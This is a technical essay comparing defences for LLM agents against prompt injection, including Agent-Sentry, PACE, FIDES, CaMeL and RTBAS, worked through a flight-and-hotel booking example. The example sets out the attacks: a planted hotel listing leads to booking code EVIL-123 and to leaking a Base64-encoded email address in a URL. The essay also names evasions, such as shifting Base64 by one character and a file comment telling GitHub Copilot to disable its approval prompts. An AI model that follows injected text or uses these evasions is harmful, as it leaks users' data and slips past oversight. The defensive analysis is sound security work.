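Shavit treats a web request as a possible leak, but *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) lists fetch_url as a read tool, alongside tools that read files and emails. It treats read tools as the way an attacker's text gets in, and tools that change or send something as the attacker's targets. Its security objective is that no side-effecting call may differ from what the user's request authorizes. Taken literally, this objective would allow an agent to send a password to an attacker with fetch_url.

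Their actual policy may be stricter. Their strongest monitor limits each task to the tools and arguments it needs, and has a rule about the flow of confidential data. Their severity scale, from 0 to 10, gives the top score to outbound traffic that carries such data. For agents near industrial equipment, they recommend closing outbound channels once the agent has read something confidential. Any of these measures could stop a leak through fetch_url, but the paper gives fetch_url no severity score or rule of its own, and doesn't state whether a page request counts as outbound traffic. Anyone who adopts the design should treat page requests as outbound traffic.

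Aljumaily and colleagues tested the monitor with two small open models, running 156 attacks on each. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of the runs, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. These success rates are low partly because the researchers judged success with the same list of permitted actions that the monitor used. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attacker got it to write a false one. The monitor allowed the call because it used the right tool for a permitted purpose. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further argument checks wouldn't remove this kind of attack.

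Metere acknowledges a similar blind spot. After an agent finishes, Metere's software compares the files and other objects that changed with a log of the actions it approved and executed. Each change must match a log entry, and vice versa. In 27,000 simulated runs, this test caught every fault Metere introduced, such as a write that bypassed approval, and raised no false alarms.

Metere points out that the test can't detect an agent that reads data and secretly transmits it, because no files change. It also can't detect the wrong content in the right file. Metere's whole system has a separate guard on outbound traffic and a scanner for sensitive data, so these limits apply only to the test. Still, they show why a complete record of changes isn't enough to establish that an agent behaved safely.

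### Permission for a tool and permission for a request

Adding outbound reads to the list of checked tools helps only if the check looks at each request. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, note that agent software commonly asks for permission once per tool. A user who approves web search has approved every query and address the agent might send, including any that contain the user's data. Agent interfaces also tend to shorten long addresses, which can hide the part that carries the data. The paper is about models that an attacker has trained to steal data, not about prompt injection, but per-tool permission has the same weakness against both.

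A developer could allow only certain domains. Zhang and Pei consider this impractical for general-purpose retrieval, whose value comes from reaching many sources. That objection is fair for a research assistant, but a booking agent needs far fewer sites, so a short list seems workable there. Even so, a permitted domain can still pass data to an attacker, as happened in the Google Forms attack on Superhuman.

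Permission per tool has the same weakness for writes. *ToolFence* (2026) distinguishes attacks that bring in a new tool from attacks that misuse one the task already needs. If a user asks for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, a check can easily block it because the task doesn't need the email tool. Protecting a user who asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill is harder. An attacker who can change the recipient doesn't need another tool, so the defence has to check the payment's parameters each time. *ToolFence* does this, and it lets the agent request an additional permission when the original plan left out a necessary step.

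Even a careful review of each tool can miss a dangerous combination. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes one tool that reads a database and another that updates projects on GitHub. Its review rejects any single tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates with outsiders, but each of these tools does only one, so both pass. An agent could then read the database and post the result to GitHub, which *ToolGuardian* stops only by checking the sequence while the agent runs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol make the same point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on the other tools in the session.

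### Withdrawing write authority after a read

Another approach is to make permissions depend on what the agent has already read. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent should lose its authority to write once it has read untrusted content, so that any later write in the session needs fresh authorization. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a version in which the software marks the model as contaminated. The agent can still summarize or analyse text, but it needs approval for high-risk actions. It regains full permissions only after its context is reset or after a clearance procedure outside the model's control.

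The main advantage is that the software doesn't need to recognise an injection, because it treats all untrusted text as possibly hostile. Clever wording therefore doesn't help the attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a similar rule, in which a person reviews even minor writes after the agent has read untrusted content. Against a model that always obeys the attacker, adding this rule to their strongest monitor reduced attack success from 23.1% to 8.7%. It also raised approval requests to 0.57 per ordinary task, from 0.31 when a person reviewed only the most severe actions. These results depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes and how quickly they tire, which the researchers did not test on people.

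The rule leaves a gap if it withdraws only write authority. In the booking example, the agent reads the altered hotel listing and then opens the attacker's page. Neither step is a write, so the software would also have to restrict outbound reads. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers quote a proposal that does this by covering any action that could send data out, however it is labelled.

The agent must also be unable to change the approval setting. Dongol recounts an attack on GitHub Copilot in which the attacker used a comment in a source file to tell the agent to switch off its approval prompts before running a command.

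A more basic difficulty is that useful agents read untrusted content almost immediately. The trip to San Francisco begins with an email from outside, so the user would have to approve the flight, the hotel and the calendar event. Three requests are tolerable, but a user asked to approve booking EVIL-123 may not know that the flight search never returned that code. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show which sources influenced the call. This would help a lot here, since few people would accept a flight code from a hotel listing, but the software can show the source only if it has tracked it.

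### Four calls under three policies

To compare how much each policy would catch in the booking example, suppose the first two compare the calls they check with a plan that includes a hotel search and a flight booking but leaves the flight code open. The third policy also traces every parameter to its source.

| Call | Check writes only | Check writes and outbound reads | Check every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
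| Read Dr. Chen's email (local read) | Passes unchecked | Passes unchecked | Passes: the mailbox search returned this message |
| Search hotels in San Francisco (outbound read) | Passes unchecked | Passes: the plan includes it | Passes: the city and dates came from Dr. Chen's email |
| Open the attacker's page (outbound read) | Passes unchecked | Blocked: the plan doesn't include it | Blocked: the address came from a hotel listing |
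| Book flight EVIL-123 (write) | Passes: the plan includes a flight booking | Passes: the plan includes a flight booking | Blocked: the code came from a hotel listing, not the flight search |

Checking outbound reads stops the request to the attacker's page, but the fraudulent booking still goes through. To stop both, the software must track where each value came from and check that the user would accept that source for it. For example, Dr. Chen's email can supply the city, but a hotel listing shouldn't supply the flight code.

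## Tracing a parameter value back through what the agent has read

To tell whether a flight code came from the flight search or from a hotel listing, a monitor has to connect the agent's tool call to something the agent read earlier. This is fairly easy in ordinary programs, where taint tracking labels untrusted data and the label follows the data through memory whenever the program copies or combines it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) explains that this method doesn't transfer directly to agents, because a language model may summarise or translate what it reads, or use it only to decide which tool to call. The surrounding software sees the text that enters the model and the call that comes out, and has to infer the connection between them.

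*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' behaviour, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. Tracing a value's origin can show influence at most, because a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

A variation on the booking example shows how the tracing methods differ. Suppose the altered hotel listing persuades the agent to open a page at stay-verify.test with Dr. Chen's email address in the path. The agent has already read the address, drchen@lab.example, in the invitation. It converts the address to Base64, a common 64-character encoding, which gives ZHJjaGVuQGxhYi5leGFtcGxl, and adds this to the domain after a slash. The resulting URL combines a destination from the attacker's listing with contents from a private email.

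### Searching tool results for the exact value

The monitor can keep the raw text of every tool result and search it for each parameter value. This requires a complete log, but no second model and no cooperation from the agent. It works well for flight codes, account numbers and email addresses, because an agent has to copy these exactly and they rarely turn up by chance. If EVIL-123 appears in a hotel listing and nowhere else, the agent almost certainly got it from the listing.

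Short or common values cause false matches. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) ignores values of fewer than three characters for this reason, though a room price of 120 could still match an unrelated number. A value may also appear in several places. If Dr. Chen's address is in both the user's contacts and a stranger's email, the search can't determine which source the agent used.

The search also misses values that the agent has changed. Dr. Chen's email gives the dates as June 15–17, but a flight search tool may need them in another format that appears in none of the results. Searching for the whole URL in the example also finds nothing. If the monitor splits the URL into parts, it can match the domain to the hotel listing, but the encoded address matches nothing. The monitor would then detect that an outsider chose the destination, but not that private data was being sent there.

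### Asking the agent to report its sources

Agent-Sentry has the agent report the sources of each parameter value and how it obtained the value. To collect this information, Agent-Sentry adds instructions to the agent's system prompt and extra required fields to every tool. It removes these fields before running the tool, so the tool receives its usual input.

A report can cover cases that a text search misses. The agent can explain that it reformatted the dates in Dr. Chen's email, and an accurate report on the URL would name both the hotel listing and the email. But the model that writes the report may already be following the attacker's instructions, which could include attributing the URL to the user. It may also get its sources wrong by mistake. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge both problems and check the reports against the raw text where they can.

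### Agent-Sentry's records and graph

Agent-Sentry records each parameter's name, value and sources, and whether the value is verbatim, derived or generated. A source can be the user's request or any earlier tool call. The agent copies a verbatim value from a source, works out a derived value from a source, and composes a generated value itself. For the fraudulent booking, an accurate record would list the flight code as the parameter, EVIL-123 as its value and the hotel search as its source, and would mark the value as verbatim.

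These records form a provenance graph. The user's request and each tool call are nodes, and an arrow labelled with the parameter's name runs from the source of each value to the call that used it. If the agent names a source that doesn't exist, Agent-Sentry treats the source as unknown and potentially hostile. AuthGraph, the defence behind the booking example, also records a run as a graph, but compares it with a graph of what the user authorized.

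The software then checks the agent's reports by searching for each value in the results of earlier untrusted tools, whatever source the agent gave. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but the number appears in a stranger's email, the search exposes the discrepancy. The search would probably miss the URL in the example, because the full URL appears in neither the listing nor the email. A separate check would at least find that the URL isn't in the user's request.

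Agent-Sentry also counts how many untrusted tools a value passed through in a row. Sequeira and Iqbal describe a count of two or more as the signature of an injection laundered through several sources. The honest hotel booking would also have a count of two or more, because the city in Dr. Chen's email determined the search that returned the hotel. Ordinary delegated work can therefore closely resemble an attack on this measure, though it is only one of many features Agent-Sentry uses.

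### Three layers of checks

A classifier first checks each proposed action. One version uses XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious, based on 17 features of the call and its graph. It allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and treats the rest as ambiguous. The other version combines 11 hand-written detectors, such as one that warns when a parameter comes from a tool that has never supplied it before.

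Neither version interprets the retrieved text, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to change the classifier's decision. In tests with three published styles of injection, Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

Agent-Sentry checks ambiguous calls against an allowlist of parameter values from earlier harmless runs. A call passes if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. The origin matters because the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. One address in the AgentDojo tests belongs to someone the user sometimes wants to email, but it is also the recipient in an attack. A list of permitted addresses alone must either allow the attack or block the user's email. Agent-Sentry detects when the address came from an untrusted tool result and sends the call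 to the last layer.

That layer is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the reported sources, a few earlier calls and excerpts from the relevant tool results. The judge looks for text that gives the agent orders instead of describing something. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the judge should accept an account number from an ordinary line of the bill but reject one from a note telling the agent to use a different account. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that the judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

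### Why the results fell on the original tasks

The seven agents in these tests come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Sequeira and Iqbal considered the original tasks too few and too uniform to train a classifier, so they had a model generate 757 more tasks and 3,734 rewordings. They kept 3,299 benign runs in which the agent completed the task and 2,081 runs in which an attack succeeded, then replayed them through Agent-Sentry. The figures below are averages across the seven agents.

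| Test | Classifier | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, trained on other new tasks | Learned | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| New tasks, trained on other new tasks | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Original tasks, trained on new tasks | Learned | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Original tasks, trained on new tasks | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |

The learned classifier blocked over a third of benign runs on the original tasks, mainly because users in those tasks delegate more. A typical request tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number, amount and reference all come from the file. Users in the new tasks usually give at least one sensitive value themselves. A classifier trained on their requests learns to treat a call as suspicious when all its values come from untrusted sources, so it blocks legitimate payments that take every value from a file. The original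 tasks also contain sequences of tools and sources that were not in the classifier's training data.

Sequeira and Iqbal argue that the new requests are more realistic because a real user would often name the payee. That may well be true of payments, but the booking example leaves nearly every value to the agent, and 64.4% seems the better guide for that kind of work. That figure is a rough estimate because the original tasks yielded only 126 benign runs. Eleven of those came from the shopping agent, and Agent-Sentry allowed five of them.

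The paper's abstract gives better figures for the original tasks, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. The researchers got these figures by testing the rule-based version on the same runs they had fitted it to. They argue that this is a fair comparison with defences whose policies already encode the full benchmark, but it gives little indication of how Agent-Sentry would handle an unfamiliar task. When they tested the rules on runs they had held back, 87.1% of benign runs were allowed and 93.2% of attacks were blocked.

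It's also unclear how much accuracy the graph adds. On the new tasks, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as all three layers together. The main benefits of the other layers are speed and less dependence on one prompt. The judge alone added 2.4 seconds to an average run, compared with about 0.07 seconds for the full system, which consulted the judge on 3.1% of actions. With a less carefully written prompt, the judge alone allowed 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

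### Outbound reads in Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry evaluates only action tools, which it defines as those with irreversible side effects. Retrieval tools appear in the graph as possible sources, but the three layers never check whether a retrieval should go ahead. Opening a web page counts as a retrieval under this definition, so the agent could send Dr. Chen's address to stay-verify.test in a page request without any check. The monitor would only treat the returned page as a possible source of later attacks. The blocking rates above don't show that Agent-Sentry would block such requests.

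An operator could reclassify the page tool as an action, but the allowlist would be little help. Agent-Sentry keeps URLs off it because they change from call to call. If the allowlist covers none of a call's parameters, Agent-Sentry sends the call straight to the judge whenever it is in doubt. A research agent that opened many unfamiliar pages might consult the judge constantly.

The judge could also miss the relevant passage. For each untrusted source, the software looks for the parameter's value and shows the judge the surrounding text. If it can't find the value, it shows the beginning of the result instead. The assembled URL appears nowhere in the hotel listing, so an instruction far down a long listing might never reach the judge.

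### Reconstructing dependencies with a second model

A second model can try to work out the agent's dependencies from a log of its messages and tool calls. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes a system that converts this log into a graph showing which data and decisions each step depended on, then checks the graph against security rules. The system doesn't require changes to the agent's model. A capable second model might recognise ZHJjaGVuQGxhYi5leGFtcGxl as Dr. Chen's address in Base64 and connect the URL to both the email and the listing.

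It might also draw the wrong connection or none at all, and the rules apply only to the connections it draws. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, which Sequeira and Iqbal criticise as a new opening for attack. *AgentArmor* concedes that a design with strict limits on information flow offers better protection in theory, because its own analysis depends on a language model. In tests on AgentDojo, AgentArmor was more effective than four simpler and fairly weak defences, including one that repeats the user's request and one that marks outside text with delimiters.

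NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, gives the second model a narrower job. Ordinary software records tool calls and memory operations in a graph, including information that the agent stores in one session and uses days later. After the run, NeuroTaint examines each call to a sink, meaning a tool with security-relevant effects, and looks for traces of untrusted sources in its parameters. It tries four tests in order:

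1. It looks for a unique random marker that the software added to each tool result, in case the agent copied the marker along with the text.
2. It measures the longest text that the source and the parameter share, and counts a match if this is at least 15% of the shorter one.
3. It compares their meanings with a model that converts text to vectors, which can detect a paraphrase.
4. It repeats that comparison on short pieces of the source, so that a hidden paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

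If none of these finds a match, a second language model reads a copy of the log in which a neutral placeholder replaces the suspicious source, and predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. If it predicts that the agent would not have, the source probably influenced the decision, even though none of its text appears in the parameters. This can catch attacks that text matching would miss, but it relies on one model's prediction of how another would behave.

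In the URL example, the agent probably wouldn't copy the marker, but the domain makes up 16 of the URL's 41 characters (39%), so NeuroTaint would connect the URL to the hotel listing. As described, it would then have no need to call the second model and might never identify the email as the source of the encoded address. The 15% threshold is also low enough to cause accidental matches. With "https://" in front, the URL is 49 characters long, and any email containing a secure link would share those eight characters, or 16% of the URL.

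Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, in half of which untrusted information reached or influenced a sink. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the 13 cases it missed, the information had become hard to recognise, mostly through repeated paraphrasing. The other three involved influence over the agent's choice of action. Most false alarms occurred when the agent wrote about the same topic as an untrusted source, or used facts that the model could have known already.

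These results give an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.928. FIDES, which enforces labels while the agent runs, scored 0.522, largely because it treats any path from an untrusted source to a sink as strong evidence that information has flowed. NeuroTaint's low number of false alarms is harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for "safe-control policies". If these policies belong to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the settings partly depended on the right answer.

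NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can help explain a leak but can't prevent one. The operator also has to list the sources and sinks. The sample policy lists web search only as a source, so NeuroTaint would not examine a search query that carried data out unless the operator also listed the search tool as a sink.

### Live values and re-encodings in PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to track values while the agent runs. The software keeps a map of "live" values, those the agent has received and might still use, and records where each came from. Before each call, it freezes the parameters and looks each one up in the map. If it finds a match, it links the call to that value's history. If it doesn't, it adds the value as a new entry without such a link.

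A further test looks for protected values, such as credentials and personal data, that the agent may have encoded. If x is a protected value and y is the text under examination, the rule is:

match(y, x) = 1 if and only if ψ(x) occurs in canon_ψ(y) for some ψ in Ψ

Ψ is a fixed list of re-encodings. The software applies each one to the protected value to get ψ(x), then looks for ψ(x) in canon_ψ(y), which is the text y converted to a standard form for that encoding. The list covers plain text, changes in case and spacing, two forms of Base64, hexadecimal, the percent codes used in web addresses, common digests (fixed-length fingerprints of data), and prefixes of set lengths.

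If the operator has registered Dr. Chen's address as personal data, this test converts it to ZHJjaGVuQGxhYi5leGFtcGxl and finds that string in the URL. Detecting the leak this way doesn't require trusting the agent or a second model. But the map would probably not connect the URL to the hotel listing, because the agent assembled the URL as a new string. PACE's formal guarantees don't cover strings that a model has recomposed this way.

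The test is also easy to evade. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so putting one extra character before the address shifts every group and produces a different string. The rule as written would miss that string unless the software also tried shifted versions. PACE's documentation lists paraphrases, translations, arithmetic encodings and short fragments as further gaps. The test can also produce false matches, because short and common protected values can appear in innocent text.

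### Influence paths and authorized effects

PACE's influence check follows the recorded connections from untrusted or protected values to calls with unsafe effects. If it finds a path, PACE makes a separate decision about how to intervene, looking for the smallest change that would break every such path, either by changing parameters or by blocking the call. In practice it nearly always blocks the call, because removing a parameter is safe only if the agent would have made the same call without it.

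The effect check lists what the call would do and compares those effects with permissions derived from the user's request. Text that the agent reads or writes can't add to those permissions. The user might therefore have authorized a payment even if untrusted data influenced it, such as an account number from an email.

The system has two configurations. The certified one, PACE-C, requires a call to pass both checks, and its guarantee covers only connections and effects that the system represents. Li and colleagues evaluated the other, PACE-P. It can restore a call that the influence check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can make certain predefined repairs without checking the repaired call again. A restored call's effects are authorized, but the untrusted source can still influence the call. The test results therefore don't directly measure how PACE-C would perform.

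The researchers tested PACE-P with three models on eight benchmarks. Across 79 comparisons, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and did not have the lowest in three. On AgentDojo, the most effective attack succeeded 48.0%, 99.8% and 100% of the time against the three undefended models. PACE-P reduced these rates to 0%, 5.1% and 8.1%. Utility fell by no more than three percentage points on any full benchmark.

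A further experiment on 1,167 cases with one of the models, Qwen-3.8-27B, shows what each check contributed. The table gives the results for the two benchmarks also used to test Agent-Sentry.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Influence paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
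| Authorized effects only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The influence check stopped every attack in these two sets, but it also stopped nearly everything else. On AgentDyn, it found a path to break in 88% of the guarded calls, and PACE-P completed tasks only because the effect check restored many of those calls. PACE-C doesn't allow calls to be restored this way, so it would probably refuse much of the work users want. Even PACE-P completed only half as many AgentDyn tasks as the undefended agent in this experiment, a far larger loss than on the full benchmark. A record of influence isn't much use as a defence without a way to decide which influences are acceptable.

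Li and colleagues also let an attacking program revise its injections in response to the defence, with up to 50 attempts per case. The program succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could be as high as about 11%. The researchers chose only attacks whose target call lacked authorization. The target call passes the authorization check in 254 of AgentDojo's 629 pairings of user tasks and attacks, and an attacker who adapts to PACE-P might do better with those.

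### Classifying a call by its effects

PACE's effect check relies on a schema, not on whether a tool's name suggests reading or writing. For each effect of a call, the schema specifies the operation, the resource it affects, whether the result persists, and which parameters determine the effect. An accurate entry for the page tool would state that it sends whatever the URL contains to the server named in it. The check could then block a call that sends Dr. Chen's address to stay-verify.test, because nothing in the user's request authorizes it.

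This handles outbound reads better than a label on the tool can, because the decision depends on the URL in each request. Local reads can remain exempt under the same rule. PACE-P has a fast path for calls that are reversible, have no outside recipient and leave no lasting effects, which includes a calendar lookup but not a request to a stranger's server.

A schema can be wrong, just as a read-only label can. If the schema listed the page tool as a reversible lookup with no outside recipient, PACE-P could release the request to the attacker's page even after the authorization check had failed. PACE would also not record a second disclosure hidden inside a tool.

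## Labelling data for trust and secrecy while the agent runs

A monitor that looks for copies of a value can lose track of it when the agent rewrites it. Information flow control instead labels data when it arrives and passes the label on to everything computed from it. The encoded string ZHJjaGVuQGxhYi5leGFtcGxl inherits the label of Dr. Chen's email address, so the software doesn't need to recognise the address inside it.

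### Labels and the join rule

The standard model comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Every value has a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where data may go. If x ⊑ y, data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y. When a program combines two values, the result takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. This operation is called the join and written ⊔:

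label(f(a, b)) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels can be combined in this way. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply the model to agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Their simplest version gives each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or private. Anything computed from any untrusted data is untrusted, and anything computed from any private data is private.

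Labels can also list people, either those who may read the data (secrecy) or those who could have written it (integrity). If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. But if those two groups could have written the two documents, any of the four people could have influenced the summary.

In the attack that sends Dr. Chen's address to stay-verify.test, the domain comes from a public hotel listing and the address from a private email. Outsiders wrote both, so the label of the finished URL is:

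(untrusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

Before each call, the software compares this label with the most restrictive one the tool accepts. If the page tool accepts nothing more restrictive than (untrusted, public), the software blocks the request.

### Two labels for a page request

Read calls need both labels because an attacker can misuse these calls in two ways. The integrity label shows whether an outsider could have chosen a value, such as the address of a page, and the confidentiality label shows whether the recipient is allowed to see what the request contains. The table shows strict versions of both checks applied to a single page request.

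| | No private data in the request | Private data in the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted address** | Both labels allow it | The confidentiality label blocks it |
| **Untrusted address** | The integrity label blocks it | Both labels block it |

When a user names a conference website, its address is trusted and opening it reveals nothing private. If the agent adds Dr. Chen's email address to that URL, only the confidentiality label prevents the leak. This check should depend on the recipient, because an airline may see its own customer's booking reference but a hotel may not. To express this, the label has to list the permitted readers instead of just marking the data "private".

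The strict integrity check often blocks reads that the user would want. Suppose the user asks for the conference's registration deadline, and the home page links to another page that gives it. The site's owner chose that link, so its address is untrusted, but the user would expect the agent to follow it. The user has not, however, agreed to share Dr. Chen's email address with the site's owner. A sensible policy for the page tool would accept some untrusted addresses but refuse to send private data to them.

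Relaxing the integrity check has risks. The linked page may contain another injection, and the agent's choice of link can reveal information even if the agent copies no private data into the address.

The decision to open an address can be untrusted even when the address itself is trusted. Dongol describes an agent that may fetch only one approved URL, with no data attached. An injection can't make this agent leak anything, but it can trigger a request that the user's task didn't call for. The software therefore needs an integrity label for the call itself as well as for each parameter.

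### Label creep

A language model doesn't show which parts of its context influenced a tool call, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Every output then gets the join of all the labels in the context, and one untrusted read makes every later call untrusted. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, known as label creep, as especially severe for agents because anything in the history could affect the next call.

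Label creep would stop the conference booking almost immediately. The second call reads Dr. Chen's email, which is both untrusted and private. After that, even a search for hotels in San Francisco would have the label (untrusted, private), and a strict policy would block it.

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks to measure how much these defences hinder an agent. They compared an ordinary agent, the same agent with enforced policies and labels that become more restrictive as it runs, and FIDES, which tries to keep untrusted data out of the main model's context.

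| Utility without attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Creeping labels, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, creeping labels cut utility from about 82% to 41%, and FIDES brought it back to about 52%. Travel tasks were an exception because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. FIDES did worse on those tasks, mainly because GPT-4o often mishandled its extra steps. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed about 62% of all tasks. Both models are old, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

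### CaMeL's fixed plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that avoids much of the problem by planning its actions before it reads any outside text. One language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, which an ordinary software interpreter runs. When a step requires understanding outside text, such as finding the dates in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This division follows the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

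The interpreter records each value's sources and who may read it, and combines these records whenever the program combines values. Before each tool call, it checks the parameters against a policy. These records are much more precise than a single label for the whole conversation, because the program's code shows which values each step uses.

In the booking example, a good plan would get the flight code from the flight search and use the hotel results only to choose a hotel. The altered listing could still lead the second model to choose that hotel, but it couldn't add a step that opens the attacker's page. It also couldn't supply the flight code unless the plan gave both sets of results to the second model in one query. In that case, the interpreter would record the hotel search as one of the flight code's sources, and a policy could reject the code.

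An injection can't add a read to the plan, but the plan may already include a read whose address comes from outside text, such as opening the link in an email. The interpreter tracks where that address came from and whether it contains private data, but this helps only if a policy covers the tool that opens the page. A developer who wrote policies only for email and payments would leave the request unprotected.

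A fixed plan alone doesn't prevent all leaks. Dongol models an agent that always sends an answer written by the second model. An injection can make that model quote the user's private notes in the answer, so the agent leaks them through a message it was going to send anyway, as in EchoLeak. Labels can stop this leak by preventing the agent from sending anything computed from the notes, but they also block legitimate answers that use them.

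*SPA* (2026) also makes the plan first, but writes it in a small language that makes every dependency between steps explicit, so the software can work out all the information flows before it makes any calls. If a tool fails or returns data in the wrong form, the software ends the task instead of revising the plan. Keeping the plan fixed makes the analysis dependable, but seems poorly suited to AgentDyn's tasks, which require replanning.

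### FIDES's hidden variables

FIDES lets the main model choose steps as it goes, but hides data that would make its context less trusted. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can pass the variable to the messaging tool without seeing the emails, and the software then fills them in with their labels attached.

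Many tasks require information about the hidden text. The main model can send a question about it to an isolated model, which has no tools and returns its answer in another variable. If the main model needs the answer to choose its next step, it can open that variable, but the answer's label then applies to the conversation.

FIDES can limit what an opened answer contains. For example, it can restrict the reply to "does this email request a meeting?" to yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information. An attacker might still change the answer but can't use it to deliver a new instruction. A choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so four options carry at most two bits. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests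 because few of the tasks needed it.

The design has two basic policies:

- **Trusted actions.** A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all of its parameters are trusted.
- **Permitted flows.** A call may send data only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

The tests used looser versions of the policies. For payments and bookings, FIDES checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels of the parameters. For most tools that send messages, a call had to satisfy only one of the two policies. If the page tool had the same either-or rule, the software would block a call only when it would send private data to an untrusted address (the bottom-right cell of the table above). The agent could still follow a harmless link, and a user could still send private data deliberately.

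The looser rule for bookings shows a limitation of two-level labels. If the flight search and the hotel listing are both untrusted, the strict policy blocks the genuine code FL-456 along with EVIL-123. The looser policy accepts either code if the main model decided to book a flight without reading untrusted text. Neither policy can specify that a flight code may come from the flight search but not from the hotel listing.

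FIDES's protection of read calls depends on which tools have policies. Costa and colleagues recognise that a web search can have effects an attacker can observe, and their rules for sending messages block untrusted links because a web request can carry data out. But they list no policy for get_webpage in AgentDojo, so that tool apparently ran unchecked. Hiding the hotel listing would usually keep the main model from seeing the instruction to open the attacker's page. If the model did read the listing, none of the listed policies would block a request for that page.

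Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES once it enforced its policies. However, they labelled a type of field, such as the body of an email, untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it. An operator can't consult a list of future attacks when choosing labels, so the result shows only how well FIDES works when its labels are right.

### RTBAS's selective labels

RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues built mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the ordinary agent loop and tries to determine which parts of the history matter for the next call. It divides the history into regions, each with its own labels, and handles each step as follows:

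1. A screener selects the regions that the next step seems to need. One version of the screener is a language model. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.
2. The software joins the labels of the selected regions.
3. It removes every region with a label that the joined label doesn't cover.
4. The agent's model proposes a call from what remains.
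5. The software compares the joined label with the tool's policy and asks the user to confirm the call if the policy doesn't allow it.

The removal step makes this safer than trusting the screener's judgement. If the screener wrongly leaves out a private email, the model can't see the email, so it can't leak it. The mistake may make the task fail, but it doesn't produce a call with a falsely harmless label. A mistake in the original labels is more serious. In one AgentDojo case, text labelled as the user's own contained an injection, and RTBAS didn't track it.

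RTBAS's simplest labels wouldn't separate the flight results from the hotel listing in the booking example. The agent needs the flight results to book a flight, and they are untrusted, so the joined label is untrusted too. That label also covers the hotel listing, so the listing stays visible even if the screener marked it irrelevant. RTBAS would require the user to confirm the booking, whichever flight code the agent chose. Zhong and colleagues mention a finer integrity label that lists the sources behind each value. With this label, RTBAS could keep the flight results and remove the listing.

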